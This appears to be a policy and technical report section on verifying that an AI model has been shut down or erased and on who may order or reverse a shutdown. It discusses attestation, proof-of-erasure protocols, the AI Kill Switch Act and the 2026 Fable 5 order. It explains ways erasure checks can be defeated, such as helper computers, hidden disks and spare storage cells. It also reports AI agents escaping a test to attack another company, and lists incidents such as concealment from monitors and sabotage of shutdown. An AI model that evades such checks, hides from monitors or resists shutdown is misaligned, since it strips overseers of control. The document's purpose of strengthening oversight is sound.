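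1. Taps on every data cable between the AI computers and the outside world copy the traffic. On optical fibres, a passive splitter diverts part of the light.
2. A device computes a hash of everything that passes.
3. An auditor later picks some of the hashes and demands the original data behind them.
4. The operator sends that data to a secure facility, which checks it for violations without exposing its contents.

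If the operator altered the data, it would no longer match the hash. A cheat could still hide information in the timing of the signals or in the message headers, so the design includes a gateway that removes those channels. Because the design uses the splitters and a shared method of generating random numbers, it does not need a processor that both sides trust.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their design is still a proposal, and it covers only the tapped cables. Someone could carry the hypothetical model out of the building on a single disk, so the guards at the gates matter too.

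### Attestation

Attestation lets a checker find out remotely what software a server is running. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes the usual hardware method. When the machine starts, a small program that nobody can change computes a hash of the next program to load and stores it in a security chip. Each program then does the same for the next, until the operating system has loaded. The chip can then sign the list of hashes, and the checker compares them with those of approved software.

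For the invented service, a valid attestation could show that a server had started with software that blocks the suspended model. This would be good evidence that the shutdown was still in force on that server, and the checker could request a new attestation every few minutes. But the hashes cover what the server loaded at startup, so they might not change if an intruder exploited a flaw later. As with confirmations of a stop command, nobody would notice if an unlisted server sent no attestation.

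Nvidia's recent AI chips extend this protection to the model itself. In a mode called confidential computing, the hardware stops unauthorised programs, including the cloud company's, from reading the chip's memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of this mode, found that the driver signs its commands to wipe freed memory and sends them to a dedicated security processor, so untrusted software cannot tamper with the wipe. This gives a checker some reason to believe that no weights remain in memory after the model stops.

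Checking a shutdown gives stronger evidence that the model has been disabled than that nobody copied its weights while it was running. *CloakLM* (2026) notes that the weights sit unencrypted in the chip's main memory, because decrypting them at every access would slow the model too much. Only access controls protect them there, so anyone who got past those controls would find a usable model.

### Proof of erasure

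If a checker distrusts a server's software, the server's report that it has erased its memory is weak evidence. Perito and Tsudik found a method for small sensors that doesn't rely on such a report. The checker fills the sensor's whole memory with random data, which leaves no room for anything else, then tests whether the sensor still holds all of that data.

1. The checker sends as much random data as the device has writable memory. The device stores it over everything that was there before.
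2. The last part of the data, at least 128 bits, serves as a key.
3. The device uses the key to compute a short digest of all the other data and returns it.
4. The checker computes the same digest and compares the two.

If the random bits are R₁ to Rₙ and the key K is the last k of them, the correct answer is

MAC_K(R₁, …, Rₙ₋ₖ)

where MAC stands for message authentication code, a digest that depends on every bit of the data and on the key.

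Because the key is sent last, the device cannot start the calculation until it has received all the data, so it has to store the data until then. With an ordinary hash, the device could update the hash as each piece of data arrived and then discard that piece, keeping its old contents. The device also cannot save space by compressing the data, because random data cannot be compressed.

Perito and Tsudik tried this on a wireless sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory. Sending the data took about 59 seconds, and computing the digest took between 28 and 95 seconds depending on the algorithm.

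A server in the invented service is far bigger. Suppose it has 30 terabytes of storage, spread over several drives that together can write 10 gigabytes a second. Overwriting it all takes 50 minutes, and reading it back for the digest takes another 50 at the same speed. Together, the 2,000 servers need 60 petabytes of random data. Sending this over a single line at 10 gigabytes a second would take 69 days, so the checker would have to bring equipment that generates the data on site.

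Perito and Tsudik also suggest computing the digest from a random sample of blocks. In their example, 1% of a device's 5,120 blocks still hold old data, and the checker tests 512. The chance of detecting the old data is 1 − 0.99^512, or about 99.4% (the paper prints 99.94%, apparently by mistake). If a server in the invented service had kept the whole one-terabyte model, a thirtieth of its storage would lack the random data, and testing 200 blocks would reveal this 99.9% of the time. If the server had kept a version compressed to 250 gigabytes, the same test would detect it 81% of the time, so the checker should test 1,000 blocks, which raises the chance above 99.9%.

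The protocol depends on the device having no outside help. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, note that a device can easily defeat such a test by having another computer work out the answer. In a data centre, a server could also send the weights to its neighbour in 100 seconds, pass the test and copy them back. Bursuc and colleagues designed protocols that tolerate a helper as long as communication with it is relatively slow, but neighbouring servers communicate very quickly. The checker would do better to disconnect each server during the test, or to test all 2,000 at once.

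In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) ran seven such protocols on three real microcontrollers. They erased only 2 to 8 kilobytes at a time, so their results show that the idea works on small devices but provide little evidence about servers. Perito and Tsudik's protocol took under three seconds on two of the devices and 23 seconds on the third, mostly because of a slow Bluetooth connection.

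The alternatives have drawbacks that grow with the size of the memory. One sends only a short challenge and took two seconds on the third device, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the memory size, so going from 8 kilobytes to 30 terabytes would multiply it by about 10^19. Three protocols from Bursuc and colleagues have formal security proofs, unlike Perito and Tsudik's. With the settings used in the trial, they guaranteed that the device had erased 90% of its memory, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fooled, but the other 10% of a 30-terabyte server's memory could hold three copies of the model.

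Even a perfect result covers only the memory that the checker filled. At the ratio in the NIST draft's example, a server with 30 terabytes of usable solid-state storage would have about 4 terabytes of spare cells that the test could not reach, enough for four copies. A normal drive offers no convenient access to these cells, but an altered one might, and Perito and Tsudik assume that nobody has altered the hardware. Gil-Pons and colleagues add that these protocols are meant to remove malicious software, not to stop a forensic laboratory from recovering data. A checker who worries about recovery also needs to use the drive's purge command. The test also does not cover any disk that the operator has unplugged.

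### How many machines to inspect

Opening servers to look for such disks is slow, so inspectors will want to examine only some of them. Suppose F of the 2,000 servers still hold a copy and the inspectors choose n at random. The chance that they find at least one of the F is approximately

1 − (1 − n/2000)^F

| Servers that still hold a copy | Inspections needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
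|---|---|
| 100 | About 60 |
| 20 | About 280 |
| 5 | About 900 |
| 1 | 1,900 |

Sampling can detect widespread failure with few inspections, but it is likely to miss a failure that affects only a few servers. If 280 inspections turn up nothing, the inspectors can be fairly confident that fewer than 20 servers still hold the model. That would be a good result for many purposes, but it is a poor one for weight erasure because a single surviving copy is enough to restore the service.

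A sample is best used to test a claim about every machine. The operator could first submit an erasure certificate for each of the 2,000 servers, and the inspectors could then check 280 of the servers by hand. One false certificate would cast doubt on all the others and justify a full search. The operator must submit the certificates before it knows which servers the inspectors will check, because otherwise it could properly erase only those.

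Neither side should be able to steer the choice of servers. In a coin-flip protocol, each side picks a secret number and gives the other a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them to select the servers. The hashes prevent either side from changing its number after seeing the other's.

### How often to check that the model is still off

Nuclear inspectors plan their visits partly around "breakout time", roughly how long a country would need to build a weapon. Harack and colleagues mention the idea when discussing how often to carry out checks, and it applies well to AI shutdowns.

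The breakout time of a suspended model is very short. The invented service could reload its weights in 200 seconds, answer questions all night and stop again before an inspector arrived in the morning. Only continuous evidence, such as frequent attestation or a network tap, would reveal this. Inspectors have more time after a successful erasure, because training from nothing would take 60 days and monthly visits would probably catch it. If a checkpoint were left over, finishing the training might take only six days.

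A limit on the connections between chips could lengthen that time. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and only slow ones between groups. The slow links would hamper the training of a large model, which requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, but would still allow the chips to answer text questions. A single group would have a 125th of the invented service's chips and would need about 20 years to repeat the original training run. Inspectors could check the limit with cameras and by examining the cables, without seeing any code. But each group contains 16 servers, each able to run a complete copy of the model, so the limit guards only against retraining.

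### Copies that nobody declared

Every method so far starts from a list of machines, cables or buildings. Showing that a listed server no longer holds the weights is a practical problem, but it is much harder to show that no copy exists anywhere else. Harack and colleagues explain that a government can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but has no similar way to prove that it lacks one. The checker therefore has to gather many kinds of evidence and judge whether a hidden copy is still plausible.

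Searching does reduce the doubt, and a simple calculation gives an idea of how much. Suppose a checker thinks there is a 10% chance that the operator has hidden a copy, and a search would find it 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%.

A second, independent search of the same quality would reduce the chance that a copy remains to about 0.5%. The 80% detection rate is the hardest number to establish. The checker could estimate it by having someone hide 20 decoy files before the search and counting how many the team finds, though someone hiding a stolen model might try harder than someone hiding decoys.

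Other evidence has to exist before the emergency:

- **Copying records.** If the operator logged every copy from the first day of training, a checker could subtract the copies destroyed from the copies made and see whether any were missing. Each entry should include a hash of the one before, so that nobody can quietly remove a line, and an outside body should hold a duplicate. A log that began after training finished leaves the earlier checkpoints unaccounted for.
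- **Limits on outgoing data.** Suppose reliable meters show that, apart from customers' answers, only 300 gigabytes have left the invented service's buildings since training began. No complete one-terabyte copy can have left by cable, but a compressed 250-gigabyte copy could have. With network taps, an auditor could find out what the 300 gigabytes were.
- **Chip registries.** A hidden copy is harmless until somebody runs it, which takes chips. Harack and colleagues recommend accounting for a resource whose total is known, because each chip with a verified use leaves less room for a secret one.

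High-end AI chips are a good thing to count. They made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to O'Gara and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart put the number of factories making the most advanced ones at fewer than 20. Chips already sold are harder to count, because there are millions of them and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where they went. They think a search might find secret data centres with more than 50,000 chips, over three times as many as the invented service has.

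A registry also has to be nearly perfect to rule out a single copy. If a country had a million AI chips and inspectors had accounted for 99.9% of them, the missing thousand could run 125 copies of the invented model. To rule out even one copy, the inspectors would have to account for all but seven chips. A registry is therefore much better at ruling out a large hidden service, or a secret attempt to retrain the model, than at ruling out a single hidden server. It would also miss a copy stored on a disk, which needs no AI chips.

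Investigators and insiders may find evidence that instruments miss. A forensic audit of the operator's computers can turn up old backup catalogues, unexplained gaps in the logs or a test copy that an engineer forgot, and interviews with staff can explain these findings. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for many kinds of agreement, and Barnett and colleagues give whistleblowers their highest readiness rating. Intelligence agencies may also learn of a hidden copy, but Harack and colleagues warn that a government may keep this secret to protect its sources.

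### What checking costs in secrecy and security

Inspectors who can see enough to confirm a shutdown may also see trade secrets, customers' data or military work. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and give two examples from arms control. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services against him. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, in part because effective inspections would have exposed the secrets of civilian biotechnology companies.

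A check exposes the fewest secrets when it reveals only the fact it is meant to establish. A power meter on a disconnected server gives away almost nothing, while reading the code that runs on the server gives away a great deal. Scher and Thiergart suggest that in some futures governments might guard such code as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons. One solution is a data centre that both sides have inspected, where software examines the secret material and reports only whether the operator complied. Scher and Thiergart call a facility that both sides trust "a tall order" and list it among the things that need early work.

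Checking also creates new targets for thieves. A thief, or an AI trying to recover its weights, could use a complete inventory of the invented service's 4,012 copies to find them. Someone could bribe an inspector who has access to the servers, and a network tap that stored the traffic would hold every customer's conversations. An operator can limit the damage by giving each inspector the list for only one site and by letting taps keep only hashes. For the model, a checker needs only a hash of the weights, which is enough to recognise an exact copy even years later and can't be used to rebuild the model.

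## Deciding who may order a shutdown and who may reverse it

An operator can normally switch off its own model at any time. Disputes arise when a government wants a model off and its operator does not, or when the operator wants to restart it and others think it unsafe. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that American lawmakers want AI kill switches but have not made clear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Four months earlier, the US government had forced a shutdown under export control laws.

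### The order against Fable 5

The Commerce Department sent the letter that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the department cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, and a provision that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. The essay calls the choice of the military-intelligence regulation odd, because the order covered foreign nationals from every country and the department did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

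In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export law, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied rules about transferring sensitive technology to the mere use of a model.

Outsiders could not compare the order with the reasons for it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not published the order, and according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Anthropic as later saying that Amazon researchers had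 bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, getting the model to find security flaws and show how to exploit them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an unnamed official who told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls, in a post that Willison reproduced. The same department therefore gave the order and decided when to end it. Rozenshtein's main criticism is that the United States has enormous power over leading AI models but no coherent legal framework for when to use it or by what standard, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical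 facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would create such a process. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The text on Lieu's website (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026) is dated 13 July, so the introduced version may differ in detail.

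The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at current US cloud prices, but only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Training the invented service's model cost about $46 million in computing, so the bill would probably not cover it. Read literally, the revenue test might also exempt a new model in its first year, if the revenue has to come from that model and not from the company's AI service as a whole. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it had earned nothing in 2025. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year and could close such gaps.

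The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to require companies to be able to take some actions, but would only have to consider requiring others.

| Measure | Place in the bill |
|---|---|
| Stop inference | Required |
| End users' access | Required |
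| Suspend risky accounts, users or patterns of use | Required |
| Shut the system down | Required |
| Slow inference, or cut the computing or access allowed | To be considered |
| Disable or restrict one capability | To be considered |
| Move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version | To be considered |

The rulemaker may therefore choose whether to require capability removal. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that the bill would require developers to be able to slow their systems, but the rulemaker could leave out that requirement too. The Secretary's emergency orders are not limited to the required actions, so the Secretary could order a company to disable its model's knowledge of virology. A company that had not prepared for this might only be able to block the subject with a filter or suspend the whole model.

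The emergency power depends on a "covered incident", which can take four forms:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its weights

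Only the second form requires a minimum level of harm, so an agent that hid one trivial action from a monitor might count as a covered incident. This gives the Secretary wide discretion. But the bill authorises a shutdown only after an incident has occurred. The concern behind the Fable 5 order was a method that researchers had discovered, and the bill would not have authorised that shutdown unless somebody had used the method to cause a covered incident.

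An emergency order would then go through these stages:

1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, determines that an incident has occurred, and orders action in proportion to it.
2. The company preserves the weights and the records of the system's activity, notifies operators and users as far as practicable, and confirms that it has carried out the order.
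3. CISA verifies this through an audit, activity records, an inspection or another forensic review.
4. The company has 48 hours from the order to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force in the meantime.
5. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal.
6. The company has 60 days from the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

A mistaken order could thus last a week before the company had even finished appealing to the official who gave it. The Secretary must also report to Congress on the incident and the action taken, but the text sets no deadline for doing so.

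Companies that broke the ordinary rules would face penalties of up to $2 million a day, rising to $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders. A company that earns $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day, would lose nearly 15 times as much from the maximum emergency penalty as it would lose in revenue by obeying. A company that earned more than $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, could find it cheaper to pay the penalty than to switch its system off, although the Attorney General could also take it to court.

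Another clause excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. It applies to the whole measure, apparently including emergency orders. If a fault caused two of the invented service's 2,000 servers to miss a stop command, a company covered by the bill might have a month to fix them without penalty, while two complete copies of the model kept running. Lawmakers could prevent this by excluding emergency orders from the clause.

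### An incident that begins in a test

The definition of a covered incident leaves out events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Without this exclusion, a developer that tested whether its model would resist shutdown might have to report an emergency every time it did. However, the attack on Hugging Face began in a structured test, and *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to that attack.

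Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would reach such an incident. It arguably would, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and OpenAI's agents had left theirs when they broke into another company's computers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still running and that everything its agents did was part of it.

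The bill may also not cover the model that did most of the damage, because it applies to companies that make the technology available to others, and OpenAI had never offered that model to customers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was on sale, so an order might apply to it but not to the more dangerous model. Lawmakers could settle both questions by extending the bill to internal models and stating that the testing exclusion ends once a system affects computers or people outside the test.

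### The bill's prospects

On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the newly elected members took office on 3 January. Otherwise, someone will have to reintroduce it. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November, which gives him more influence. Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman, has also supported requiring a kill switch.

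The next Congress may be more receptive. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will have a new opportunity to regulate AI when they take control. It also says this will be difficult, partly because President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. In September he and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord based largely on voluntary measures such as audits.

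### The European power

The European Union already has a power to remove a model from its market. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model there, under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, according to The Next Web. (A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks.)

| | AI Kill Switch Act | EU power | Fable 5 order |
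|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | European Commission | US Commerce Department |
| What the decision covers | Inference, access or the whole system | A model on the EU market | Use by foreign nationals |
| Position | In committee in late November 2026 | In force since August 2026 | Lifted in June 2026 |

Withdrawing the invented model from the EU market would not by itself remove any of its 4,012 copies, and the operator could keep serving customers elsewhere. Withdrawal suits a product that breaks European rules but is a weak response to an agent that can attack European computers from a data centre in another country. Internal models are also a problem. The Next Web considers it unsettled whether the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents covers the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI says it never placed the main model on the market. Outsiders cannot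 tell whether the Commission has used its power to withdraw models, because its AI Office does not publish this information.

### How likely an emergency has to be

Waiting for proof can be expensive, and so can stopping for nothing. Suppose a needless one-day shutdown of the invented service costs C = $5 million, while failing to stop it in a real emergency costs L = $500 million. If p is the probability that the emergency is real, stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)C and waiting has an expected cost of pL. Stopping is better when pL > (1 − p)C, or

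p > C / (L + C).

The threshold in this case is 5/505, or about 1%. An operator who thinks there is a 3% chance of a real emergency should therefore stop the model, even though the alarm is probably false.

L should include only the losses that stopping would prevent. If agents had already planted programs elsewhere that would do half the damage anyway, L would fall to $250 million and the threshold would rise to about 2%. The threshold depends just as much on the cost of a needless stop.

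| Cost of a needless stop | Loss from waiting | Stop if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $500 million | 1% |
| $50 million | $500 million | 9% |
| $500 million | $500 million | 50% |
| $5 million | $50 billion | 0.01% |

The people deciding may not bear all of these costs. If the operator would bear the whole $5 million but only a tenth of the $500 million, its own interests favor a threshold of 9%. An official who would be blamed for a disaster but lose nothing from a false alarm has the opposite bias. A company will tend to order a shutdown too late and a government too early, which is a reason not to give either sole control.

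### Automatic stops and human decisions

Staff need time to check an alarm, and under OpenAI's 30-minute review, the suspicious activity can continue while they investigate. The alternative is to pause the activity automatically and have staff decide within half an hour whether to restart it.

If costs grow evenly through the day, a 30-minute pause of the invented service costs about $104,000 and, in a real emergency, prevents about $10.4 million of damage. The threshold is still 1%, but each false alarm costs 1/48 as much as it would with a full day's shutdown. If the monitor raised a false alarm in 1% of the hours in a year, or about 88 times, full-day shutdowns would cost about $440 million a year and half-hour pauses about $9 million.

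Automatic triggers suit short, reversible pauses of particular agents or tests. A sudden half-hour pause may harm a hospital far more than the average user, so the hospital's service should move to a backup or have a separate trigger. An attacker could also set off automatic stops. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) treats the switch itself as the danger. The risk is greatest if one forged signal can stop every service at once, and separate triggers for each site would limit the damage.

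The decision to shut down the whole service for days should remain with a human, because somebody has to weigh harms that a monitor does not measure, explain the choice afterwards and answer for it. Ryoji Morii, a business founder, points out in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?* that a legal kill switch also needs a clear record of why somebody used it.

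### When nobody knows the probability

The 1% threshold looks more precise than it is, because nobody has enough experience of AI emergencies to estimate p well. Suppose the monitor catches 99% of real emergencies and, as before, raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary hours. If one hour in 10,000 contains a real emergency, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) = 0.98%,

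which is just below the threshold. If emergencies are ten times as common, the probability is 9% and the operator should clearly stop. If they are ten times as rare, it is 0.1%. A few years of records would reveal the highest of these rates, which means about nine emergencies a year. They might not distinguish the other two, which mean roughly one a year and one every 11 years.

The cause may be as uncertain as the danger. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else. For a shutdown, p has to be the probability that the model to be shut down is causing the harm. If there is a 10% chance that an attack is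 under way, and a 5% chance that the invented model is behind it if so, p is 0.5% and the operator should look for other explanations first. Stopping the wrong model could also deprive defenders of a useful tool.

Laws can avoid probabilities by using observable events as triggers, as the AI Kill Switch Act does. It is easier for investigators to establish that a system interfered with its shutdown than to agree on a probability. But such a trigger works only after the event has happened. The bill also asks the Secretary to consider requiring measures that would apply when there is evidence of a "credible risk". This suggests a sensible division in which companies pause their own systems on weak evidence and the government needs stronger evidence to force a longer stop.

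### Misuse of the power

A government could use a shutdown order to punish a company, favour a competitor or silence a service that its opponents rely on. R Street, a free-market think tank, asks whether the Fable 5 order means the US government has a kill switch to use on American AI laboratories whenever a vulnerability surfaces. It argues that all software has vulnerabilities and that fixing them is normal engineering.

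Some evidence suggests that the worry about retaliation is realistic. According to TechRound, after Anthropic refused to allow its Claude models to be used for autonomous weapons, the Pentagon tried to blacklist the company under a procurement law it had previously used against foreign adversaries. A federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation. The case involved a government using a security power against an AI company during a dispute, although it did not involve a shutdown.

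The AI Kill Switch Act provides some protection against misuse, including the court review and the report to Congress. But one Secretary decides, and the two officials consulted have no veto. The bill also exempts nonpublic information submitted by companies from freedom-of-information laws, which protects trade secrets but could make a weak case for a shutdown harder to expose. Misuse would be more difficult if each order were published with a summary of the reasons and expired after a few days unless a court or an independent panel confirmed it. Neither requirement would delay the first response.

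Commentators in TechRound disagree about who should have the power to order a shutdown. Ranjith Raghunath would leave regulation mainly to the companies, because he thinks the government is already using regulation to coerce them. Rafael Sarim Oezdemir wants a purpose-built international authority, since companies have a conflict of interest and governments might abuse the power. Mike Litvinenko prefers that companies keep an emergency stop while a public body holds the formal authority, with technical staff, a clear standard of evidence and court oversight. His arrangement seems the most practical because it doesn't depend on a new international institution and still works if the company refuses to act. However, the public body would need technical staff in place before an emergency who could judge the evidence within hours.

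### Services that depend on the model

A shutdown order can harm services that depend on the system even when everybody acts in good faith. CEPA, a think tank focused on US-European relations, says the Fable 5 order came with no warning or transition period. It says the order, which was meant to stop attackers, hurt people defending computer networks and angered Europeans, who lost a service because of a decision in Washington.

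TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about business continuity under the AI Kill Switch Act. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require backups. An emergency order, however, need only be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill does not explicitly require the Secretary to weigh the harm the order itself would do. Companies would notify their users only after receiving the order, so a hospital might have only minutes to adapt.

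An order could reduce this harm by naming services that must keep running. In the invented case, hospitals and emergency services need about 100 servers running a backup model, so the authorities could stop the dangerous model everywhere and still keep those customers connected. That works only if somebody has tested the backup and listed the customers beforehand. Letting the dangerous model keep running for those customers would be riskier, because even one server can hold a complete copy of it.

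### Keeping or erasing the weights

The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company under an emergency order to preserve its model's weights, so the order would suspend the model rather than delete it. This duty could conflict with a deletion order from the Federal Trade Commission, although the commission's Everalbum order exempted material that the company had to keep under another law.

Preserving the model keeps evidence for investigators and allows recovery from a mistake. Suppose the authorities could stop the invented service only by erasing its model. A needless erasure would cost $46 million for retraining and $300 million for 60 days without the service, or $346 million in total. With L still at $500 million, the threshold for acting would rise from 1% to 41%. Because suspension is available, only the remaining danger of keeping the weights can justify erasing them.

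The main dangers are theft and later reuse. If each of the 2,012 copies that survive a suspension had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least one would be stolen is about 87%. With three copies, it would be 0.3%. The bill's duty to preserve "the model weights" does not obviously require keeping every identical copy, so an operator could keep three encrypted ones, divide the key among several people and erase the rest. The operator should also keep an example of any altered version, because an intruder's changes may be important evidence.

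Even three copies are too many if a thief could use the model to kill a great many people. Once investigators have what they need, a separate order could require erasing the last copies. The bill has no procedure for issuing such an order and sets no end to the duty to preserve. Lawmakers could add a procedure that requires a court's approval, since nobody could undo the erasure.

Another argument for preservation concerns the AI itself. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) consider what American law should do if some future AI systems qualify as natural persons, with a right to continued existence. They ask whether such rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous AI, as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others fear. They do not think current language models qualify, and they do not advocate building systems that would.

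Alexander and Simon distinguish an off-switch, which stores a system's weights and state so that it can resume, from a kill switch, which destroys the system. They compare the off-switch to quarantine, involuntary commitment and detention before trial, which restrict a person's liberty to protect the public. They add that a digital system already pauses between clock ticks, so a suspension is only a longer pause. They conclude that the law could permit an off-switch in almost every situation relevant to safety, whereas permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

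The argument depends on moral and legal assumptions that many people reject, but they can still support an off-switch because it also preserves evidence and makes recovery possible. The bill requires preserving the weights and activity records, while Alexander and Simon's off-switch also preserves the system's state, such as an agent's unfinished work and memory. Saving that state could help investigators too, but it should not delay the stop in an emergency. The comparison with detention also implies that suspensions should be reviewed regularly, since a suspension that nobody ever reconsiders has much the same effect as deletion.

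### Who may restart the model

Ordering a shutdown should be easier than reversing one. Suppose five people at the hypothetical service can each order a shutdown on their own, and each has a 20% chance of being unreachable or unwilling in an emergency. If their failures are independent, the chance that nobody acts is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. The disadvantage is that needless shutdowns become more likely. If each person has a 2% chance of ordering one in a given year, the chance of at least one is nearly 10%. Reviewing each shutdown quickly would limit the disruption.

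A restart should need at least two approvals, one from the operator's technical staff and one from a reviewer who neither runs the service nor profits from it. If each would approve 10% of unsafe restarts and they judge independently, both would approve only 1%. Their judgments would be less independent if the reviewer relied entirely on the operator's report, or if either relied on the suspended model's own account of what happened.

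The government official who orders a shutdown should not have the only say over ending it. That official may be reluctant to admit a mistake, or may lift the order under political pressure before the danger has passed. The AI Kill Switch Act lets a company petition the Secretary and go to court, but it doesn't set an expiry date for orders, require regular reviews of them or provide a standard for lifting them. A better procedure would let an independent technical body decide whether to restart the system, and let both the company and the government appeal that decision to a court.

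The threshold calculation also works in reverse. Keeping a safe model off for another day costs $5 million, while restarting a dangerous one risks $500 million, so the reviewer should approve a restart only if the probability that the danger remains is below about 1%. As with shutdown drills, showing this by testing alone would take 299 trials without a failure, and the model might behave differently when it is back in service. The operator should therefore also have to show that:

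- it knows what caused the incident and has reproduced the failure in isolation
- the repair prevents that failure, including when outside testers try to get round it
- staff have accounted for every copy and replaced every credential the model could have used
- the shutdown mechanism has passed a new drill

OpenAI did not meet the first condition in July 2026, when it resumed its cybersecurity tests before its staff understood how the agents had been working together.

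If the government wants to keep a model off after the operator has met these conditions, it should have to show what danger remains, in a closed hearing if the evidence is secret. Otherwise the operator could repair the original fault and have no way to find out what else it had to fix.

A reviewer can approve a restart in stages. The operator of the invented service could first run 20 of its 2,000 servers for several days, with people watching and no outside credentials for the agents. It could then move to 200 servers and finally to all of them, with a new approval at each stage. Starting with a few servers limits the harm from many copies working together, but if a single copy could do the harm, the reviewer has to be satisfied that a restart is safe before the first server starts.
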